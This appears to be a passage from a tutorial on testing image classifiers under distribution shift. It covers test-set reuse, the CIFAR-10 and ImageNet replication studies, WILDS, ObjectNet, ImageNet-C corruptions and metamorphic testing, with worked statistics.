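After that, the developer freezes the set by storing the exact list of files with a checksum, a short code that changes if the list does. Without a frozen list, people tend to use an image's odd appearance as a reason to delete it when the model gets it wrong, and the score gradually rises even though the model hasn't changed. Rerunning an old model on the set reveals this, because its score should stay the same. Real labelling errors need correcting, but the corrected set is a new version, and the older models have to run on it too.

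### How often to consult the test set

Even a clean, frozen test set becomes less reliable with repeated use. Suppose a developer tries 100 versions of a model, all with a true accuracy of 90%, on 1,000 test images. Chance moves each score by about one point, and the best of the 100 will score around 92.4% if their errors are independent. Versions of one model usually share many errors, so the gain from luck is smaller.

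The risk grows when each new version depends on earlier test scores, as *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) explains. If the developer designs all $k$ models before seeing any score on $n$ test items, the largest error from chance is roughly $\sqrt{\ln k/n}$, or about two points for 100 models and 10,000 items. If the developer sees each score before designing the next model, the worst-case error for a task with two labels is roughly $\sqrt{k/n}$, or ten points for the same numbers. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019) proved in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* that the worst-case error is smaller with more labels.

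In practice, reusing test data has done less harm than this. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) describes a study of Kaggle, a site for machine learning competitions, in which rankings on heavily used public test data predicted rankings on hidden data very well.

That record may not carry over to robustness tests, which report many scores at once. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) gives a mathematical argument that reacting only to clear improvements over the previous best, the usual protection, can weaken when a model can be best in many ways. Automated development adds to this problem because an AI agent can consult a test set far more often than a person would. In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026), one existing method for self-improving agents accepted 71 false improvements even with 10,000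 evaluation items.

The developer should use the validation set for daily work, log every use of the test set, and decide in advance how many uses to allow. *Dive into Deep Learning* suggests keeping several test sets and turning the old one into a validation set after each round. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) describes a more technical option, an algorithm that returns the result from the training data unless it differs from the result on the held-out data by more than a threshold. The algorithm also adds noise to its comparisons.

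### Rebuilding CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

By 2019, researchers had been tuning image classifiers on the same two test sets for almost ten years. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new versions of both by following the original procedures, to see whether the classifiers would score as well on them.

CIFAR-10 has ten classes of tiny images, which its creators took from a collection of 80 million web images filed under keywords. Recht and colleagues found the keyword of every CIFAR-10 image and drew new images from the same keywords in the same proportions. Matching only the classes could have produced a different mix of images, since the most common keyword in the airplane class was "stealth bomber". One author chose candidates by the original labelling instructions, another reviewed them, and they removed near-duplicates of the old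 images. They ran no classifier on the new images during collection. The new test set, CIFAR-10.1, has about 2,000 images.

To build ImageNet-V2, Recht and colleagues collected photographs from Flickr, as the original ImageNet team had, with similar upload dates. Paid online workers saw grids of 48 photographs and picked those that showed a given object. At least ten workers judged each image, and the share who picked it is its selection frequency. Recht and colleagues then chose ten images for each of 1,000 classes so that the selection frequencies matched those of the old images.

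Every model did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet, where the best model went from 82.9% to 72.2%. Writing $L$ for the error rate, $S$ and $S'$ for the old and new test sets, and $D$ and $D'$ for the distributions behind them, the change splits into

$$L_S-L_{S'}=(L_S-L_D)+(L_D-L_{D'})+(L_{D'}-L_{S'}).$$

The first term is the effect of tuning on the old test set, the second is a difference between the distributions, and the third is sampling error, which is about one point here.

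The ranking of models hardly changed on the new test set, and better models lost less accuracy. On CIFAR-10, new accuracy was about 1.69 times the old accuracy minus 72.7 percentage points, so models with 90% and 95% on the old set would get about 79% and 88% on the new one. This suggests that tuning to the old test set was not the main cause of the drop. If it were, newer models should have lost more than older ones, because researchers had seen more years of test scores when they developed them.

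Recht and colleagues offered a simple model of why a ranking can survive such a drop. Each image has a difficulty, normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and each classifier has a skill $s$. With $\Phi$ as the cumulative normal distribution,

$$\text{accuracy}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right).$$

If the images get harder, every classifier does worse but their ranking stays the same. For example, with $\sigma=0$ and skills of 1.5 and 1.0, raising $\mu$ from 0 to 0.5 lowers the first classifier's accuracy from 93% to 84% and the second's from 84% to 69%. The gap between the classifiers widens, as it did on CIFAR-10.

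Several other explanations failed. About 8% of the old CIFAR-10 test images had near-duplicates in the training set, but these accounted for only 0.6 points of accuracy for a model with 93% accuracy. (Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do we train on test data?*, counted 3.3% by their own criterion, and 10% for the related CIFAR-100.) Adding half of the new images to the training data raised one model's accuracy on the other half only from 84.9% to 85.1% or 85.4%. Nine graduate students labelled the hardest images from the old and new CIFAR-10 test sets about equally well.

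Selection frequency turned out to matter a great deal. Recht and colleagues made three versions of the new ImageNet set from the same pool of Flickr photographs:

| How they chose images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Match the old images' frequencies | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Take images with at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Take the ten highest in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

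The old images averaged 0.71, so the first version should have been the closest match. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) argued in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that it was not, because ten workers give only a noisy estimate of how many people would pick an image. An image that 60% of people would pick may get eight votes out of ten by luck. Flickr's raw search results contain many mediocre images, while ImageNet's creators had already removed most of theirs, so eight votes are more likely to be luck for a Flickr image than for an ImageNet one. In Engstrom and colleagues' simplest model, with ten workers per image and plausible settings, the "matched" set behaves like a mixture of 71% ImageNet-quality images and 29% raw Flickr images.

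They showed the images to 40 workers each and found average frequencies of 85.2% for the old set and 80.7% for the new one. After a statistical correction for this difference, the average drop in accuracy fell from 11.7 points to 3.6 ± 1.5 points. Each point gained on the old set then corresponded to a gain of about 1.0 points on the new one, compared with 1.13 before the correction.

The correction depends on a fitted model and applies only to ImageNet-V2, because CIFAR-10.1 did not use selection frequencies. It also weakens one argument against overfitting, that better models gain even more on new data. But the better models still keep their full advantage, which heavy overfitting would have reduced. The remaining 3.6 points could come from tuning, small differences in the images, or differences among the workers.

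Neither new set is a safe substitute for an ID set, since following the same collection procedure did not reproduce the same difficulty. Models scored nearly the same on Yadav and Bottou's reconstructed MNIST digits, which came from the original collection, as on the old test set. Recht and colleagues advise dataset builders to set aside an extra test set from the original collection and keep it hidden for several years. A developer can do this with almost no extra work when splitting the data.

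### When the training data are a web crawl or secret

A model trained on captioned web images has no list of labels and no official test set, so matching its training data means holding out part of the same crawl and labelling it for the task. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) did this for two web collections, LAION and YFCC, by searching the captions for ImageNet class names and holding out a class-balanced set. Such labels contain errors, which human labelling would reduce, and the balanced set does not reproduce the class frequencies of the crawl.

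The more common substitute is ImageNet, which can mislead. When Shi and colleagues used ImageNet as the ID set, models trained on YFCC looked more robust than models trained on ImageNet, but the result reversed when they used YFCC as the ID set. A model does relatively badly on an ID set that doesn't match its training data, so its OOD score looks good by comparison. Comparing models with different training data therefore requires more than one ID set.

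If the training data are secret, nobody can confirm that a test set is ID. The best substitute is usually a set of new photographs taken under ordinary conditions. If the developer has fine-tuned the model on their own data, a held-out part of that data is a true ID set for the fine-tuning stage. Any other set should be called a "reference set" in the results. The performance drop on other sets will look too large if images from the reference set leaked into training, and too small if the reference set is unlike the training data.

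### Test data used for retraining

Images that the developer uses for retraining can no longer serve as test data, even if the model got them wrong the first time. Most classifiers got 99% to 100% on the CIFAR-10 test images that had near-duplicates in training, and a retrained model will do about as well on the images it used to get wrong. If a team retrains a model on its foggy test photographs and tests it on them again, the score will improve a lot, but the model may not do any better on new foggy photographs.

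The developer should split each new batch of failures before retraining, with the same grouping by patient, road or video, and add only one part to the training data. The developer can then test the model on the other part to measure whether the retraining worked, and on the original ID set to check whether the model has become worse at ordinary inputs. The second check requires that none of the new training images show the same objects as the ID set.

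## Collecting real data from other distributions

Some rows of the road-sign plan, such as Austrian roads and night drives, need photographs from outside the original collection. Developers usually get labelled data with a natural shift in one of four ways:

| Way | Main cost | What a lower score can show |
|---|---|---|
| Hold out a site, camera or year from existing data | Less training data, often an extra training run | A loss on new sites of the kind already collected |
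| Reuse a public dataset for the same task | Time spent matching the labels | A loss on a very different source, usually without a clear cause |
| Take new photographs under instructions | Pay, checking and many discarded images | Which of the controlled changes causes the loss |
| Photograph existing images again | A camera rig and machine time | A loss due to light and camera settings |

### Holding out sites, cameras and years

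*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) contains ten datasets that test models on new hospitals, cameras, countries, years or users. The scores below come from networks that were standard in 2020, and stronger models may do better, but the splits are still worth copying.

One dataset comes from wildlife cameras that take a burst of pictures when something moves. It has 203,029 photographs from 323 cameras, sorted into 182 classes, one of which is "empty". Koh and colleagues randomly assigned 243 cameras to training, 32 to validation and 48 to testing. For the ID set, they used photographs that the training cameras took on days not used for training, and they never split a burst between sets.

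Their network's macro-F1 fell from 47.0 on the ID set to 31.0 on the new cameras, but its accuracy fell only from 75.7% to 71.6%. About a third of the pictures are empty, and accuracy mostly reflects those and the common animals, while macro-F1 weights every species equally. Macro-F1 also covers only the species present in each set, and the two sets don't contain exactly the same species, so part of the 16-point drop may come from that difference. Scoring both sets on only the species they share would remove that part.

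The precision of such a test depends more on the number of cameras than on the number of photographs. The same network was 62.7% accurate on the 32 validation cameras, nine points lower than on the 48 test cameras, although the cameras were divided between the two sets at random. One camera supplied a single photograph and another 8,494. A margin of error that treats the 42,791 test photographs as independent would therefore be much too narrow. The tester should score each camera separately and calculate the margin of error from the variation between cameras.

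The medical dataset consists of small squares cut from microscope images of lymph nodes, and the network must predict whether each square contains tumour. The squares come from 50 slides, ten from each of five Dutch hospitals. Koh and colleagues trained on three hospitals, used the fourth to choose settings, and tested on the fifth, which they picked because its images looked the most different. Average accuracy over ten training runs was 93.2% on ID squares, 84.9% at the fourth hospital and 70.3% at the fifth.

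The ID squares came from the same 30 slides as the training squares, so the 93.2% is probably too high, as with any split that puts images of one patient in both training and test sets. To check whether the fifth hospital's slides were harder, Koh and colleagues moved one of the ten into the training data and tested on the other nine. Accuracy on those nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%. Since the test images were the same both times, about 12 points of the loss came from unfamiliarity. Unfamiliarity probably accounts for more than that, because one slide is very little training data.

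Training a copy of the network on some data from the new source requires labels for that data, but it can change the conclusion a lot. In another WILDS dataset, the task is to identify the type of building or land use in a satellite picture. The training pictures are from before 2013, and the test pictures are from 2016 or later. In the region where the network did worst, its accuracy fell about 25 points, from 57.4% on ID pictures to 32.8% on the later ones. A copy that also trained on some later pictures reached 48.6% on later pictures, so the estimated effect of the shift is about 16 points. The other nine points may be because the later pictures are harder, or because the copy trained on too few of them.

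To hold out a site, a developer has to train without its data. The developer can train one copy of the model this way for the test and then train the released model on every site, but the test score applies only to the copy. With five hospitals, it is worth training five copies, each without a different hospital, since the fourth and fifth hospitals above differed by almost 15 points. A team that buys its model cannot do this and has to find sites that the vendor did not use.

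### Reusing a public dataset

ImageNet's creators told their annotators to collect only photographs. For *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues collected the renditions this excluded, including paintings, cartoons, embroidery, origami and toys. They searched Flickr for phrases such as "lighthouse cartoon", paid online workers to pick the pictures that showed a lighthouse, and had graduate students check the result. The dataset, ImageNet-R, has 30,000 pictures in 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. ResNet-50, a standard image network, was 92.1% accurate on ordinary ImageNet pictures of those classes and 36.1% accurate on ImageNet-R.

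ImageNet-Sketch has 50,000 black-and-white drawings covering all 1,000 classes, according to *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026). ImageNet-R includes the ImageNet-Sketch drawings for the shared classes, except for mirrored duplicates, completely black images and a "pirate ship" class that contained the wrong pictures. A tester who averages the scores on the two sets therefore counts many drawings twice, and one who uses ImageNet-Sketch alone should clean it first.

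These launch scores are now history. *IronViT* (2026) tested several recent models that match a picture to class names written as text:

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PE-Core-L | 83.6% | 95.3% | 90.2% | 73.5% |
| SigLIP2-So400M | 83.8% | 95.8% | 85.6% | 76.0% |
| C-RADIOv4-SO400M | 81.1% | 94.6% | 80.9% | 68.9% |

The ImageNet column covers 1,000 classes, some of which are nearly identical breeds of dog, while ImageNet-R covers 200, which Hendrycks and colleagues chose partly so that any confusion between them would be a gross error. Higher accuracy on ImageNet-R therefore doesn't show that the models recognise cartoons better than photographs. The fair comparison is with ImageNet accuracy on the same 200 classes, which Hendrycks and colleagues report for ResNet-50. Renditions are also common on the web, so ImageNet-R may not be OOD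 at all for models trained on web images.

### Matching classes and labelling rules

Two datasets rarely have the same classes. Ponnock (2026), in *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?*, trained classifiers on 100 ImageNet classes, of which ImageNet-R covers only 19 and ImageNet-A only 15. Ponnock therefore computed ID accuracy on only the covered classes, so that both scores were for the same classes. These scores are still weak evidence about the classes that are not covered, such as the 85 missing from ImageNet-A.

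The tester matches the classifier's labels to the public dataset's by comparing definitions and sample images, because class names can be ambiguous. ImageNet, for example, has two classes called "crane", a bird and a machine. If the public dataset only has "dog" and the classifier distinguishes breeds, any predicted breed counts as correct for a dog image. The tester leaves out classes with no counterpart.

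The classifier may choose a label outside the shared list. Suppose it gets 700 of 1,000 pictures right, confuses shared classes on 180, and gives an outside label to the other 120. If the tester counts outside labels as errors, its accuracy is 70%. If the tester lets it choose only among the shared labels, it might get 80 of those 120 right, for an accuracy of 78%. Either rule is defensible, but the tester has to apply the same one to the ID set, or the difference in rules will create or hide a drop in accuracy.

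Datasets with identical label lists can follow different labelling rules. In the wildlife data, some ecologists gave every picture in a burst the same animal label, even when the animal had left the frame, while others labelled each picture separately. Koh and colleagues think this lowers the ID and OOD scores equally, because both sets contain both kinds of label. But if a developer trains on pictures labelled one at a time and tests on a public set labelled by burst, the classifier loses points for correctly answering "empty" after the animal has left. People can find such differences by relabelling a few hundred items from each dataset under one written rule and comparing the results with the original labels.

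### Test sets built from a model's failures

ImageNet-A consists of 7,500 unedited photographs, in 200 classes, that standard classifiers get wrong. Choosing images this way biases the set against the classifier used to filter them.

For example, suppose models A and B each get 800 of the same 1,000 photographs right, and there are 120 that both get wrong. If a tester keeps only the 200 photographs that A got wrong, A will score 0% by construction and B will score 40%, although the two were equally accurate on the full set. B's score depends on how much its errors overlap with A's.

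So a score on ImageNet-A does not estimate accuracy on any source of photographs. The set is still useful as a collection of hard images, and PE-Core-L's score of 90.2% shows that a model can classify most of them correctly. Comparisons should leave out the classifier that filtered the images and its close relatives, since similar models tend to make similar mistakes.

The same bias affects teams that build test sets from a model's errors in live use, as did some of the engineers Shankar and colleagues interviewed. A new model will look better than the old one on a set of the old model's errors, even if it is no better overall. The errors are useful for showing which condition causes trouble. To measure accuracy in that condition, the team should collect examples of it, such as every sign on a foggy route, without looking at the model's answers.

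WILDS has a milder form of this bias, because Koh and colleagues kept only datasets on which the shift caused a large drop in performance. They left out, for example, a dataset for recognising objects in driving scenes from different places. The drops in WILDS are therefore larger than a developer should expect from an arbitrary change of site.

### Taking new photographs under instructions

People usually photograph a chair upright, from the front, in a room where chairs belong. A classifier can learn to rely on these habits, and doing so will raise its score on test photographs from the same websites.

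In *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) removed photographers' habits by randomizing how objects were photographed. They paid online workers to photograph household objects at home, and a program randomly chose one of four rooms, three camera angles and 50 rotations for each photograph. An animated box on the worker's phone showed how to hold the object. For nearly all the objects, workers saw no example pictures, because examples would have steered them towards one kind of chair or teapot.

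The 5,982 workers took 95,824 photographs, and Barbu and colleagues kept 50,000. In 23% of the photographs, the worker didn't have the right object and had photographed a picture on a screen instead. About 20% came from places where many workers operated together, so the same backgrounds recurred. About 10% showed the wrong room, a face or private information, and some photographs had several faults. The checkers rejected only clear violations, since removing every confusing picture would have made the test easier.

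Each photograph took about a minute and a half, which cost 25 cents at an average wage of $10 an hour. The workers' pay comes to about $24,000, or 48 cents for each photograph in the final set. Software and checking cost extra.

ObjectNet has 313 classes, 113 of which are also in ImageNet. On those 113, six well-known classifiers from 2012 to 2018 did 40–45% worse than on ImageNet. The drop could come from the objects' rotation, the camera angle or the room, but also from ObjectNet's phone cameras and poor indoor light. ObjectNet records the first three for every photograph, so a tester can compare upright chairs with overturned ones within the dataset. Because those three were assigned at random, the two groups are alike in other respects, apart from any unevenness that discarding photographs may have introduced.

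ObjectNet covers only indoor objects that people can safely move, and workers matched the requested rotation only to within about 20 degrees. The dataset is still in use. *TuringViT* (2026) includes it among six image recognition tests and reports that its own model scores lower on it than SigLIP2-L, another recent model. Barbu and colleagues forbid training on the photographs, and put a one-pixel red border around each so that people can recognise copies in other datasets.

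Drivers who choose their own routes will probably prefer clear days and easy roads, so the road-sign developer should have a program pick the route and hour at random, which takes little effort.

### Photographing existing images again

Baek, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, changed only how the camera captured each picture. They showed 2,000 ImageNet pictures on a large screen in a dark room and photographed them with the ceiling lamps on and off, varying the camera's light sensitivity, shutter speed and aperture. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-ES, has 202,000 images. Its test part contains 54 combinations of lamp and manual camera settings, as well as shots with automatic exposure.

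The labels came with the original pictures, so collecting the data mainly took equipment and time. A program ran the camera and paused for one second between settings. At that rate, the 182,000 shots with manual settings took at least 50 hours.

A picture on a screen gives off its own light, which makes the room's lighting matter less. *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (2025) repeated the experiment with printed photographs under six kinds of lighting and compared 12 models. Three of them, with the camera on automatic exposure, scored as follows:

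| Model | Original pictures | Photographed from a screen | Photographed from prints |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.0% | 32.1% | 17.6% |
| OpenCLIP-h, trained on web images with captions | 94.9% | 79.0% | 45.5% |
| DINOv2-g, trained on 142 million images | 94.7% | 84.3% | 62.8% |

DINOv2-g was the best of the 12, so even strong models lose a lot of accuracy in poor lighting. Much of the loss depends on the exposure. Baek and colleagues measured ResNet-50's accuracy on the screen photographs at 32.2% with automatic exposure and 80.1% with the best manual settings. They found those settings using the test labels, so 80.1% is an upper limit. Still, a team whose classifier fails after a change of camera should try other exposure settings before retraining. The best settings for a classifier are not always the ones people prefer, and some of the best-scoring photographs looked washed out.

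Some combinations of settings destroy the picture, and an average over all 54 combinations includes these invalid inputs. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal Under Visual Perturbations*, sorted the combinations into mild, severe and extreme by the average accuracy of 44 classifiers. This is quick, but people may still recognize the object under settings where every classifier fails. It is safer to show people a few photographs from each combination and drop the combinations in which they cannot name the object.

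Re-photographed pictures help a tester check whether programmed corruptions predict the effect of real ones, but because the pictures are flat, they cannot show how light falls on a real object.

### Separating site from season

In StreetView StoreFronts, another dataset from Hendrycks and colleagues, a classifier identifies the type of business from a picture of its shop front. The training pictures were taken in the United States, Canada and Mexico in 2019 with a new camera system. Each OOD test set changed the country, the year or the camera. ResNet-50's error rate rose from 27.2% on the ID set to 56.7% on pictures from France, but the other changes raised it by at most 1.4 points, to 28.6% with the old camera, 27.7% for 2017 and 28.3% for 2018.

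Changing one thing at a time cannot show whether two changes together do more harm than their separate effects suggest. For that, the tester needs all four combinations. Suppose the road-sign developer labels 500 photographs for each combination of country and season and gets these accuracies:

| | Summer | Winter |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 94% | 88% |
| Austria | 91% | 76% |

If the developer had only the German summer and Austrian winter photographs, they would see an 18-point drop in accuracy and might blame Austrian signs. The full table shows that accuracy is 6 points lower in winter than in summer in Germany, and 3 points lower in Austria than in Germany in summer. If these effects added up, accuracy in the Austrian winter would be 85%. It is 76%, so the combination lowers accuracy by another 9 points.

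With 500 separate signs in each cell, the 3-point effect of Austria has a margin of error of about 3.3 points either way, so it could be zero. The 6-point effect of winter has a margin of about 3.5 points and is probably real. The extra 9 points have a larger margin, about 5.7 points, because they depend on all four cells. The developer should look at the errors from the Austrian winter first. Deep snow on mountain roads might explain them, and in that case more summer photographs from Austria would not help.

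This design would take the whole budget of 2,000 labels. With 250 photographs in each cell, the margin on the extra loss grows to about 8 points, so the developer could barely detect an extra loss of 9 points. The developer should therefore test all four combinations only for the two changes most likely to make each other worse. The four cells also need the same mix of sign types, or the developer must average over types using the same weights in every cell.

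Sometimes a combination does not exist, for instance when each hospital has only one model of scanner. Scanning the same tissue slides on each hospital's scanner would separate the scanner's effect from the patients'. If that is impossible, the tester should report the result as the joint effect of the hospital and its scanner.

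## Making shifted test data by altering existing inputs

A developer can also make shifted test data by changing a labelled photograph in a way that should not change the right answer. A stop sign with added fog is still a stop sign, so the foggy copy needs no new label. If the classifier gets the original right and the copy wrong, the developer counts a failure. The best starting point is the ID set, because each altered copy then has an ID original with the same sign, background and camera, and only the fog can explain a difference in the classifier's answers.

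Altering existing inputs works only if the change preserves the label. In *Fuzz Testing based Data Augmentation to Improve Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Gao, Saha and colleagues require that the altered image is still a valid input and looks similar to the original to a human, and therefore has the same label. Their opening example is a road sign that a network reads correctly until the image is rotated by one degree.

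Whether a change preserves the label depends on the task. Mirroring a photo of a cat doesn't change its label, but mirroring a "keep right" sign turns it into a "keep left" sign. The answer can also depend on the label, since enough blur makes an 80 speed limit sign look like a 60 well before it makes a stop sign unrecognizable. The developer should check every planned change against each label.

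### The ImageNet-C recipe

ImageNet-C is the standard example of this method. Hendrycks and Dietterich applied 15 corruptions to ImageNet's validation pictures:

| Group | Corruptions | Where they occur |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | Low light, the random arrival of light at the sensor, bit errors |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Poor focus, textured windows, a moving camera |
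| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Outdoor scenes, ice on a lens, changing daylight |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression | Lighting, stretched image regions, enlarged small pictures, small files |

Each corruption has five severities, so every picture has 75 altered copies. Where possible, the program also varies the corruption within a severity, for instance by generating a new fog pattern for each picture. It saves the copies as lightly compressed JPEG files, so even the "noise" pictures have a little compression damage. A developer who builds a similar set should save the unaltered pictures in the same format, or the comparison will include the effect of the file format.

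Fog usually hides an object more than a change in brightness does, so a plain average of error rates would depend mostly on the hardest corruptions. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide by the errors of a reference model. If $E_{s,c}$ is the classifier's error rate on corruption $c$ at severity $s$, its corruption error is

$$\mathrm{CE}_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\text{ref}}_{s,c}} .$$

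Suppose a classifier's error rates in fog are 30, 35, 40, 50 and 60% at the five severities, and the reference model's are 60, 70, 80, 90 and 95%. The sums are 215 and 395, so the corruption error is 215/395, which means the classifier makes about 54% as many errors as the reference model. Its average error rate is 43%, which readers can easily confuse with the corruption error, so the tester should report both.

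The average over all 15 corruptions is the mean corruption error. Hendrycks and Dietterich used AlexNet, a network from 2012, as the reference, and noted that any baseline would do. But scores computed with different references are not comparable.

A second score, the relative corruption error, measures how much accuracy a model loses compared with clean pictures. It subtracts each model's clean error rate from its error rate at every severity before dividing. If the clean error rates in the example are 10% for the classifier and 50% for the reference, the sums become 165 and 145, and the relative corruption error is 114%. The classifier is much more accurate than the reference at every fog severity, yet it loses more accuracy, partly because the reference is already wrong on half the clean pictures and has only 50 points left to lose.

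Real networks showed the same pattern. ResNet-50 had a mean corruption error of 76.7% and a relative mean corruption error of 105.0%. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness itself had barely changed between AlexNet and ResNet, and that the newer networks did better on corrupted pictures mainly because they did better on all pictures. One exception was DenseNet-121, which had a higher clean error rate than ResNet-50 (25.6% against 23.9%) but a lower mean corruption error (73.4%).

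The mean also hides which corruptions a model handles badly. ResNet-50's corruption error was 57% for brightness and 89% for frosted glass. A developer who cares about one condition should look at the error for that condition.

Hendrycks and Dietterich ask developers not to train on the 15 test corruptions, and to say so if they do. They provide four others for tuning: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and colour saturation. They also cite earlier research in which training on one kind of blur was not enough to handle other kinds. If the road-sign developer wants fog in the training data, the test should use a different fog program, and real foggy photographs if possible. The rule against training on test corruptions is hard to enforce for models trained on web images, which is why LAION-C was created.

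A related test, ImageNet-P, uses short sequences in which a picture changes slightly from frame to frame, for example by sliding one pixel at a time. The score is how often the network's answer changes between frames. ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, changed its answer in 15.6% of the steps when the picture's scale changed. The test needs no labels, so a developer can run it on any road video. But a network that gives the same wrong answer to every frame gets a perfect score, so developers still need to measure accuracy.

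### Rotations, shifts and simulated weather

Some models output a number instead of a label. *DeepTest* (Tian, Jana and colleagues, 2017) tested three networks that predict a steering angle from pictures of the road. All three had placed well in a self-driving contest run by Udacity, an online school. *DeepTest* altered the pictures by changing their brightness and contrast, by blurring, shifting, scaling, shearing and rotating them, and by adding fog and rain with Photoshop filters.

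Nobody can write down the right steering angle for every possible road image, but adding rain to an image should leave the angle nearly unchanged because the road's shape stays the same. Software testers call this kind of rule a metamorphic relation. It describes how the outputs for two related inputs should compare, without giving the right output for either.

The rule needs some tolerance, because a car can safely steer at slightly different angles. DeepTest accepts the network's angle $\theta_{t}$ on an altered picture if

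$$(\hat\theta-\theta_{t})^2\le\lambda\,\mathrm{MSE}_{\text{orig}},$$

where $\hat\theta$ is the human driver's angle and $\mathrm{MSE}_{\text{orig}}$ is the network's mean squared error on the unaltered pictures. A small $\lambda$ produces false alarms and a large one misses real errors. The angles run from −1 to 1, where 1 means 25 degrees. If the mean squared error is 0.04, $\lambda=1$ allows a deviation of 0.2, or 5 degrees, and $\lambda=3$ allows about 8.7 degrees. This means that a worse network gets a wider tolerance. To compare networks, it is better to fix a limit in degrees based on what is safe on the road.

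Tian and colleagues found thousands of errors, many of which could cause a crash. They did not count large rotations, because the correct steering angle may change when the picture turns by 30 degrees. To decide which alterations to keep, they checked that the network's mean squared error on the altered pictures was close to its error on the originals. This check can hide the worst failures. If a network steers badly in all heavy fog, its error there will be high, and the check will discard heavy fog as an unfair test. People should decide which alterations are fair by looking at the pictures.

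An average over altered pictures also hides how unevenly the failures are spread among the original pictures. In *Understanding Local Robustness of Deep Neural Networks under Natural Variations*, Zhong, Tian and Ray (2020) made many copies of each picture, rotating them by up to 30 degrees and shifting them by up to three pixels, about a tenth of the picture's width. They define a picture's neighbor accuracy as the share of these copies, plus the original, that the network gets right. Their three networks were 89% to 91% accurate on ordinary CIFAR-10 test pictures, but 42% of the test pictures had a neighbor accuracy below 0.75, and 20% had one below 0.50.

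The fragile pictures were largely the same for different networks. Neighbor accuracy differed by less than 0.2 between any two networks for 60% of CIFAR-10 pictures and 81% of pictures in a house-number dataset. Fragility seems to depend partly on the picture, but all three networks were of the same broad type and might share weaknesses that other models lack. Most fragile pictures lay close to the boundary between two classes in the networks' feature space. Copies of more fragile pictures received a wider variety of wrong answers.

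Zhong and colleagues used this scatter to find fragile pictures without needing labels. They made 15 rotated and shifted copies of each picture and measured how widely the network's answers varied. With a cut-off of 0.75, the method's F1 score, which accounts for both missed pictures and false alarms, averaged 96.5%. Much of this success follows from the test's design, because they used the same kinds of rotation and shift to define fragility and to detect it. A more informative result is that the network gave correct and confident answers to the original versions of many fragile pictures, so a tester who looks only at low confidence will miss them.

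They also added rain and fog to pictures from a driving simulator. For one steering network, 45.8% of the pictures it originally handled correctly had a neighbor accuracy below 0.75.

Uneven fragility affects the margin of error too. Suppose the road-sign developer makes 20 foggy copies of each of 200 photographs. The 4,000 results are not independent, because copies of a fragile photograph tend to fail together. If the correlation between two copies of the same photograph is $\rho$, then $n$ photographs with $m$ copies each are worth about

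$$\frac{nm}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent results. With $\rho=0.5$, the 4,000 copies are worth about 381. At 80% accuracy, the margin of error is then about 4 points either way, whereas treating the copies as independent would give 1.2 points. More photographs would help much more than more copies.

### Combining changes

Pictures taken from a car at night often have both noise and motion blur, so some altered copies should combine changes. Four changes with six levels each, counting "none" as a level, give $6^4=1{,}296$ settings, and all 15 ImageNet-C corruptions would give about 470 billion. Many of these settings produce pictures that nobody could recognize.

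*TESTNAV* (Arif, Hartung et al., 2026) searches for settings that greatly lower the model's accuracy while keeping the pictures close to the originals. These two aims conflict, so there is no single best setting. Suppose setting A lowers accuracy by 20 points with a similarity of 0.8, and setting B lowers it by 15 points with a similarity of 0.7. A is better on both counts, so the tester can discard B. Setting C, which lowers accuracy by 30 points with a similarity of 0.6, is worth keeping because it lowers accuracy more than A does. The settings that no other setting beats on both counts form the Pareto front.

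TESTNAV searches for this front with a genetic algorithm, which improves a group of candidates over many rounds. It starts with 110 random settings and runs the model on the whole test set under each one. In each round, it mixes pairs of settings and changes some levels at random to make new ones. It then keeps the 110 settings, old or new, that come closest to the front, favoring those that differ from the rest.

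For pictures, Arif and colleagues used speckle noise, glass blur, brightness and pixelation on 10,000 small ImageNet pictures, with a network that was 86.7% accurate on the originals. They measured similarity in two ways. SSIM compares the structure, brightness and contrast of each altered picture with its original. KID, a version of MMD that uses features from the Inception network, compares the altered set as a whole with the original set. They also ran all 1,296 settings, to know the true front:

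| Changes in the setting | Possible settings | On the front (SSIM) | On the front (KID) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 20 | 9 | 4 |
| Two | 150 | 12 | 7 |
| Three | 500 | 4 | 14 |
| Four | 625 | 2 | 2 |

Under SSIM, 18 of the 27 best trade-offs combine at least two changes, so testing only single corruptions misses most of them. Testing just the 170 settings with one or two changes would find 21 of the 27. Under KID, those settings include only 11 of the best trade-offs, so the value of this shortcut depends heavily on how the tester measures similarity.

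The search itself gave a moderate gain. TESTNAV found the whole front up to 2.15 times faster than the other methods that also found all of it, but it needed between 35.8% and 89.3% of all settings. Arif and colleagues compared the searches on the image task, one text task and two code-writing tasks, using two similarity measures for each. TESTNAV found the front earliest in three of these eight comparisons, and simpler searches were faster in the other five. Searching for similarity alone came close to TESTNAV, while searching for damage alone did much worse.

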